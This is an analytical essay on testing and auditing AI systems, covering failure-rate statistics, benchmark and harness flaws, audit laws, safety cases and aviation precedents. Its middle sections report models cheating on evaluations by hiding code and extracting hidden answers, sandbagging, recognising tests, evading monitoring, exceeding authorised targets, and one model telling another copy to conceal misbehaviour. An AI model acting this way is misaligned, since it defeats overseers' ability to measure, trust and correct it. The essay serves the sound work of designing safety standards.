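Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants to know how large *p* could be before a perfect record became implausible. At the usual 95% confidence level, this means finding the *p* for which a perfect record has only a 5% chance:

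(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The equation therefore becomes *np* ≈ 3, or:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. Claiming a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, since a chatbot that has a million conversations a day and fails in one of every 10,000 would fail 100 times a day.

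The result means that a model with a true failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%. One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 474 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

How much a perfect score shows depends on the number of trials, though developers often report one as if it were conclusive. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but if the test had 100 trials, Astra's true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. With 10,000 trials, it would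 probably be below 0.03%.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

To show a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour, a tester would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 34 years, but the software would be obsolete by then.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether there was a way around this problem for software that controls aircraft or reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a slightly different calculation, the expected wait for a single failure if the software fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

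They then considered whether engineers could extrapolate from early testing. As programmers remove bugs, the failure rate falls, and a statistical model can project the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after programmers removed six bugs. But to reach the target, they would have had to find much rarer bugs. Across six programs, the last bug they needed to find would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

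Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

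AI safeguards can also fail together, so multiplying their separate miss rates can understate the risk. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and a second AI system that monitors the answers also misses one in 100. If their failures were independent, only one in 10,000 would get past both. But if the two systems were trained on similar data, the same unusual wording may get past both. In the worst case, the second safeguard adds nothing and the combined rate is still one in 100. A standard should require developers to test the safeguards together instead of multiplying their separate results.

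Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept a less demanding target or give up on proving the target by experiment. Later work has qualified this conclusion without overturning it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that standards will make it an explicit objective because it isn't practical in every case. Butler and Finelli made an exception for software that acts very rarely. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try ten a second, testing it against even their target takes only 16 days.

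Aviation keeps its one-in-a-billion target anyway, but regulators judge the software mainly by how its makers wrote and checked it.

AI developers have an advantage over the aircraft engineers of 1993 because they can run thousands of copies of a model cheaply. Three million trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million. The bottleneck is checking each trial for failures. If a person needed five minutes per trial, checking three million would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. Another AI model can check them much faster, but its mistakes limit what the test can prove. If it misses one failure in ten, some sets of trials that include failures will appear to have none.

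### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions the model will receive in use. This is roughly true for a tool that sorts ordinary customer letters, but false when somebody is trying to make the model fail.

Suppose a filter stops all but one in 100,000 possible wordings of a dangerous request. A tester who tries 30,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who writes a program to try a million wordings is almost certain to find one that works, and can then reuse it every time and publish it. Although the filter has not changed, its failure rate in practice rises from one in 100,000 to nearly 100% for anyone who knows that wording.

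Running more random trials does little to solve this, because an attacker can keep searching after the test ends. Someone searching deliberately can also combine flaws that look harmless on their own, as US government testers did with ChatGPT Agent.

A standard for safeguards against misuse should measure how much effort it takes to break them. It could require a team of specialists to attack the model for a stated number of hours, with stated tools and knowledge of how the safeguards work. The result would be a claim such as "six specialists found no general way past the filter in 500 hours". This doesn't give a probability of failure, and a better team might succeed in a day, but it describes the threat more accurately than a 99.99% pass rate on random questions.

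China's minimum pass rates for chatbots have the same limitation, since they depend on a bank of prepared questions.

### One model, three time horizons

Even without an attacker, a numerical limit means little unless the standard also specifies how to measure the number. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

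The model cheated more often in this test than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
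|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

If a standard required extra safeguards above 40 hours, the same model would be below the limit by the first method and above it by the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that improves itself, but it based this largely on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

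Testers usually count cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can complete tasks without cheating. It makes less sense for a safety limit, because a model that finds and exploits a hole in its test has demonstrated a skill that may be dangerous elsewhere. It also gives models lower capability scores the more they cheat, so the least trustworthy model could look the safest. A standard should require testers to report scores with cheating counted as failure and as success, and to compare the higher one with the limit unless they can show that the cheating exploited a flaw that real systems would not have. Testers should also report the rate of cheating, which METR notes can change with the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

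### One model, two harnesses

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can change the result as much as a new model would. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can continue its earlier work. The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap between the best scores.

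ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

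OpenAI had complained about this effect before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could retain its reasoning and compress its conversations. A developer has an interest in choosing the settings that make its product look best, but when the test measures a dangerous capability, it has an interest in using a weak harness, which keeps the model below the threshold.

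For a safety limit, the relevant harness is the best one a capable attacker could realistically build or buy. In this case the better harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for Astra's 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

### A flawed answer key

A benchmark's questions can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers long used to compare their models. OpenAI created it in 2024 from an older benchmark, and three software engineers independently reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones.

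OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark, covering 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the company found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem, for example, required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed.

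The 59.4% applies only to the problems audited, which were those that gave the model trouble. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not have been real.

Other errors raised the scores. The benchmark problems came from public websites that developers use for training data, and every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Because bad tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, no fixed adjustment can correct the result.

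OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The company warned that such flaws can distort safety decisions as well as research priorities.

A standards committee is unlikely to write better questions on its first attempt than the engineers who checked these, so it should require audits of the test, keep some questions secret, and let the technical body that maintains the test withdraw faulty questions quickly.

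### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in use, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected an official test, and a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. It did not publish how often this happened or show that it changed the results. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR are more worrying, because in some of them the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

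Test awareness can distort measurements of both risk and capability. A model that recognizes a test may refuse a dangerous request that it would accept from a customer. It could also deliberately do badly in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, and so stay below the level that triggers stricter safeguards. Running more trials doesn't solve either problem. After 30,000 clean trials, the tester would know only that the model rarely fails when it recognizes a test.

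METR was somewhat reassured by the misconduct it saw, because OpenAI had detected and shared fairly obvious misbehaviour and would probably have noticed anything worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's 0% for exceeding its authorised target could therefore mean either that the model behaves better or that it recognises this kind of test.

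Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it suspects a test. METR had access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. But METR said that nobody can confirm in an ordinary pre-release test that a model is not evading the monitoring. Confirming this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

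### What a test standard has to fix

Two competent laboratories following the same test standard should get similar results. Ziosi and colleagues list several reasons why this often does not happen today. Testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than its later users will have, and small changes in the prompt can alter the score. The table lists what a standard would need to specify, with illustrative clauses.

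| What to fix | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Model version | The report identifies the exact version and states which safeguards were on. The developer repeats the test after any update that makes the model more capable. |
| Tools | The tester uses the strongest harness and tools that the expected attacker or customer could obtain, and publishes a result with a common harness for comparison. |
| Effort to draw out ability | The standard sets minimum numbers of attempts and tokens, and requires the tester to try several prompts. The tester continues until extra effort no longer improves the score much. |
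| Scoring of cheating | The tester defines cheating before the test, reports how often it occurred, and gives the result with and without it. |
| Sample size | The tester sets the number of trials in advance, according to the limit that the test has to support. |
| Uncertainty | The tester reports a 95% confidence interval and compares its less favourable end with the limit. |

Test results depend partly on whether the model's filters are on, so it matters which version is tested. METR received both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. A standard can require tests of both at moderate extra cost.

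Testing every model with the same tools and effort makes the comparison fair, but it may understate what a model can do if those conditions don't suit it. The table therefore requires two results. Buyers and researchers can use the result from the common harness to compare models, while the result from the strongest available harness should determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The sample size must be fixed before the test because a developer could otherwise repeat the test until it got a good result. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. A developer that ran the whole test 20 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one failure-free run to show the regulator. The standard should therefore require the developer to report every run, including any it stopped early.

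Whether a model passes can depend on how the standard treats uncertainty. Suppose the limit on the time horizon is 24 hours. By METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is 11.3 hours, which is below the limit, but the upper end of the interval is 40 hours. Under the clause in the table, the developer would have to add the safeguards or pay for more long tasks to narrow the interval. A rule that used only the central estimate would give the developer no reason to do either, and a company could pass as easily with a small, careless test as with a large, careful one.

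## How is compliance checked, and by whom?

A test standard can specify the number of trials and the tools, but somebody still has to confirm that the developer followed it. This may be the developer itself, a certification company, a notified body, an auditor required by law, or a reviewer who examines the developer's argument that its system is safe. These checks rely on different evidence, so passing one is little indication that a product would pass another.

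| Route | Who checks | Main evidence | Who pays | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own declaration | The developer | Its own tests and technical files | The developer | The developer takes legal responsibility for its claim |
| Management certificate | A certification company | Policies, records and interviews | The developer | The organisation had working procedures when the auditors looked |
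| Notified body | A private body that an EU state has authorised | Technical documentation, quality management, sometimes the model and its data | The provider | The system met the legal requirements, on the evidence examined |
| Required audit | An independent firm | Unredacted safety documents and internal records | The developer | The developer largely followed the law and its own framework |
| Safety case review | A regulator or other expert | A written argument and the evidence for it | The developer pays for the case; funding for the review varies | The reviewer found the argument convincing for the stated use |

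### The developer's own declaration

Under the EU AI Act, most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will check their own compliance. A company that sells a recruitment tool, for example, checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity, much as a toy maker does under EN 71.

The declaration has some value because it is a written claim that the authorities can later disprove, and a false claim can lead to a fine. But no outsider has checked for mistakes before the sale, and the company's own staff may overlook the same problem twice. Frontier developers are in a similar position under California's SB 53, which does not require anyone to verify their statements.

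### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification company. The auditors normally read the written policies first and then visit to see whether staff follow them. They interview managers and inspect a sample of records, such as risk assessments and corrections of past problems. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

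Sampling lowers the cost of an audit but can miss faults. If five of a company's 100 risk assessments were missing and the auditors asked for 20 at random, they would have about a 32% chance of asking for none of the five.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI work and does not show that a particular model is safe. Auditors do not have to test models for dangerous capabilities. A developer that follows its procedure but reaches the wrong conclusion about a model may still qualify for certification. The certificate also stays valid when the company releases another model a year later, even if the auditors have never seen it.

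### Notified bodies and BSI's new schemes

Certain biometric systems are the main exception to self-assessment under Annex III. They include systems that recognise emotions or identify people remotely, such as by picking out a face in a crowd, but not systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Unless the EU cites the missing standards before the duties begin in December 2027, these providers will need a notified body to assess their systems.

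Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* outlines the procedure, which the AI Act sets out in Annex VII. The notified body reviews the technical documentation, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. It issues a certificate if the system passes.

A notified body's assessment is stronger evidence than a management certificate because it concerns a particular system. But the provider supplies much of the material, and a dishonest company can deceive its examiner, as a French maker of breast implants did. No notified body assesses a general-purpose model as such, so these assessments do little to check frontier developers.

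The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. One follows the Annex VII procedure for biometric systems, but BSI was not yet a notified body under the AI Act when it launched the scheme. Until it becomes one, it can help a company prepare but cannot provide the formal certification. Its competitor DEKRA was slightly further ahead because the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for the same kinds of system in March, though DEKRA had not announced its designation as a notified body either.

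BSI's second scheme tests finished applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language, and it takes account of the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. A bank could use it to check whether its chatbot quotes the right interest rates. The measures that Biometric Update lists do not cover dangerous capabilities, such as the underlying model's ability to help a criminal attack the bank's network.

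The third scheme assesses how a company manages the risks of one product, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the "BSI Mark of Trust". Neither the NIST framework nor the ISO/IEC standard sets an acceptable level of risk, so a customer could easily read too much into the mark.

To show why such schemes matter, BSI cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. This is evidence of demand for BSI's services, but it does not show that validated tools are safer.

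### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 will add an independent check to the self-reporting that California and New York rely on (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's definition of a large frontier developer. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, such a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result.

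The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict notes and copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little proof if the developer later disputes a finding.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

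Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, and the auditor finds that one of four models was released before the test was complete. The auditor must report this if it is a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A competitor whose framework promised a much weaker test could receive a clean report if it completed that test on time, because the Act, like SB 53, lets developers choose their own thresholds.

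The audit also covers only the Act's section on frameworks and public reports. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check it directly, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

A developer may comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois law if Illinois accepts the two as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. Tam notes that several bipartisan proposals in Congress include mandatory audits, but none has become law.

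### California regulates the auditors

California approved two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them and the procedures for suspending them. It must first consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

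The organisations that assess companies may accept payment from them, at reasonable market rates that do not depend on the result. Using one may help a company in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards for these assessments, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, each applicant instead proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency can reject a poor proposal, but two approved organisations could still test the same model differently, and a developer could hire whichever had the easier test.

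The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client, was responsible for the subject of the audit within the past year. Their reports must describe what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access.

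Registration is much weaker than a licence. Auditors have to describe their methods and qualifications, but the law does not require an examination before they start work. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's existing rules. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the law and refer the case to the attorney general.

Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from taking one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later may still be lenient.

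### A proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would cover more than Illinois requires. Auditors would verify a company's claims and compare its practices with regulations, its own policies and industry best practice. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's test agent did in Australia.

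The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company.

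At the two highest levels, the auditor relies even less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

Auditors would get more access for higher levels of assurance and broader audits. They might study the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the company's governance records, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, or an AI system could summarise material that the company cannot share directly. This would be a large change from December 2025, when most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

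Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They accept that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no auditor can currently assure the public that a frontier developer has not been deceptive, however much access the law provides.

They acknowledge other limits too. Audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against, and a company that volunteers bears costs that its rivals avoid. The framework suits closed models better than those whose weights anyone can download. A change to a model can also make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would need extra reviews after major releases or incidents to keep its findings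 current.

Some contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. More auditing could bring these organisations more work or influence, but the proposal describes fairly openly what audits cannot yet do.

### How to build a safety case

In an audit, the auditor checks a company against a set of requirements. In a safety case, the developer must instead argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use, and the reviewer looks for weaknesses in the argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

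The developer starts with a claim about a particular system and its use. It divides this into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence, and it explains why the evidence is sufficient. One small part of a safety case for a coding agent might read:

- Claim: The agent cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own.
- Argument: The simulated networks in the tests are easier to attack than a well-defended real one, and the agent had the best tools that an attacker could obtain. If it fails in the tests, it should also fail against the real network.
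- Evidence: The agent failed in all 60 attempts. Security specialists compared the simulated networks with real ones and confirmed that the test tools were suitable.

The reviewer can challenge specific claims in the argument. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 5%, so the claim that the agent "cannot" break in is too strong. The reviewer might also doubt that the simulated networks were easier, or suspect that the agent recognised the test and held back. The developer could respond with more tests or a weaker claim. It would also have to revise the case if an update made the agent more capable.

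A good safety case can show exactly which assumption a release depends on. But approval means only that the reviewer found the argument convincing, so an approved system may still be dangerous if neither the developer nor the reviewer thought of a hazard.

California, New York and Illinois do not require safety cases. The closest European equivalent to a safety case for frontier models is the model report under the Code of Practice.

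### Safety engineers criticise the AI version

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that safety cases for frontier AI depart from established practice in important ways. They give the example of a published framework that links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without the argument that should connect the two.

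Their broader complaint is that work on AI safety cases usually starts too late. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case during development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Frontier AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a release, by arguing that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not simply because they didn't crash in tests. An AI developer could similarly explain how it changed training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

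Engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely confirms a decision the company has already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case could harm a developer's judgement and that its time would be better spent collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that producing a proper safety case should involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

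They also oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards, because each case should be tailored to its system. A standards body could still specify what a safety case must contain, such as its assumptions, the evidence against its claim and the events that would require revising it.

The criticism about timing is persuasive, particularly since testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers understand much of how an engine's parts produce its behaviour, while AI developers cannot reliably predict what a model will learn from its training data. Safety cases for frontier models will therefore probably have to depend more on tests than those for aircraft do. Documenting the earlier decisions would still help a reviewer see which risks the developer had considered before it had a finished product to defend.

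### Auditors who depend on their clients

Most outside checks are weakened because the company pays for them and usually chooses who carries them out. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to approve doubtful cases, especially when nobody has agreed what counts as a failure. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI auditors may have very few clients. Only six companies, for example, have promised to hire external auditors under the White House Accord.

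Illinois forbids an auditor's fee from depending on the audit's result, but this rule covers only the current year's fee. If an auditor charges $5 million a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years, a first report that makes the client switch auditors would cost it $45 million in future fees.

Mandatory rotation would reduce that incentive. With a three-year limit, the same auditor would have only $10 million of future fees at stake after its first audit, and it would know a successor might find its mistakes. But each new auditor would need time to understand the company, and there may be too few qualified firms to rotate. Neither Illinois nor California requires rotation.

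Making auditors liable for negligence would give them a reason to be strict. Illinois's penalties fall on developers, and its law gives victims no new right to sue. A victim might be able to sue an auditor under existing law but would have to show what a careful auditor would have done, which is difficult without accepted methods for auditing frontier AI. But strict liability could drive auditors out of a small market or encourage them to qualify every conclusion so heavily that readers learn nothing from it. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as it leaves no gap in liability.

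Public accreditation could exclude incompetent auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. California's designated organisations are a step in this direction. But accreditation alone would still let a company choose the most lenient auditor, so the supervising body would also have to repeat some audits and punish auditors who missed serious problems.

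A public body could also assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested such a system for pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

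Having an agency assign auditors addresses the conflict of interest most directly, although this would depend on the agency's competence and fairness. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, so its legislature could extend the charge to fund audits.

The Gujarat auditors also had a numerical limit to compare their measurements with, which AI auditors lack. An independent AI auditor can already determine whether a developer ran the tests in its framework and whether the right executive approved the release, but it has no agreed basis for rejecting a threshold it considers too high. Until regulators provide one, a law could require auditors to give a separate opinion on whether the developer's thresholds are reasonable and to publish their reasons. The developer could pass the compliance audit and still have to answer that opinion in public.

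## What do aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and cars show?

Inspectors of aircraft software, pressure vessels and car exhausts check them against agreed requirements, which auditors of frontier AI mostly lack. But the Boeing 737 MAX, the PIP breast implant and Volkswagen's diesel cars all passed official checks before they became scandals. They passed for different reasons, some of which matter more for AI than others.

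### DO-178C: stricter duties for more dangerous software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards organisation, wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, traces the DO-178 series back to 1982. A joint committee worked on the current edition from March 2005 to November 2011, with instructions to keep it compatible with the 1992 edition wherever possible.

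The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't require DO-178C, but its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as one acceptable way to comply with the law. A company that chooses it should meet every objective that applies to its software and show the FAA the evidence on request. Europe's regulator, EASA, also recognises the standard. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the European guidance as harmonised with the FAA's as far as practicable.

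Safety engineers first work out the worst effect that a fault could have on the aircraft. This effect determines the software's level, which sets the number of objectives.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
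| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The main requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but at level A someone other than the author has to check more of the work, and the tests are more thorough. Suppose a program lets the engines reverse their thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are spinning or the pilot has pressed an override. At level C, a single test might be enough to run the statement that reverses the thrust. At level B, the tester also needs a case in which the program doesn't reverse the thrust. At level A, the tester must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests, compared with eight to try every combination.

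The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. For a decision with 20 conditions, the level A method needs at least 21 tests, while trying every combination would take more than a million.

An inspector can check all this from the test records. But the standard doesn't set a failure rate, and its objectives mostly concern how people plan, write and verify the software. Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the largely implicit argument that connects these objectives to safety. They observe that the argument relies on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the whole system. A company could therefore meet every objective with software that correctly implements a dangerous specification.

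### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people on board. Both times, a sensor gave false readings and the plane's MCAS software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The software worked as Boeing had designed it, but the design broke the company's own guideline that MCAS should not interfere with recovery from a dive.

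The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces the fault to decisions made years earlier. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds.

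In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign.

Many of the people who checked the aircraft for the FAA worked for Boeing. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who then act for the regulator while the company pays them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in which such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, an employee knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a broken sensor warning and did not tell the FAA. In Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure".

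The House staff blamed excessive delegation and called the result regulatory capture. The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the review's report, found that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays adequately involved. Here the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. Its oversight office had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

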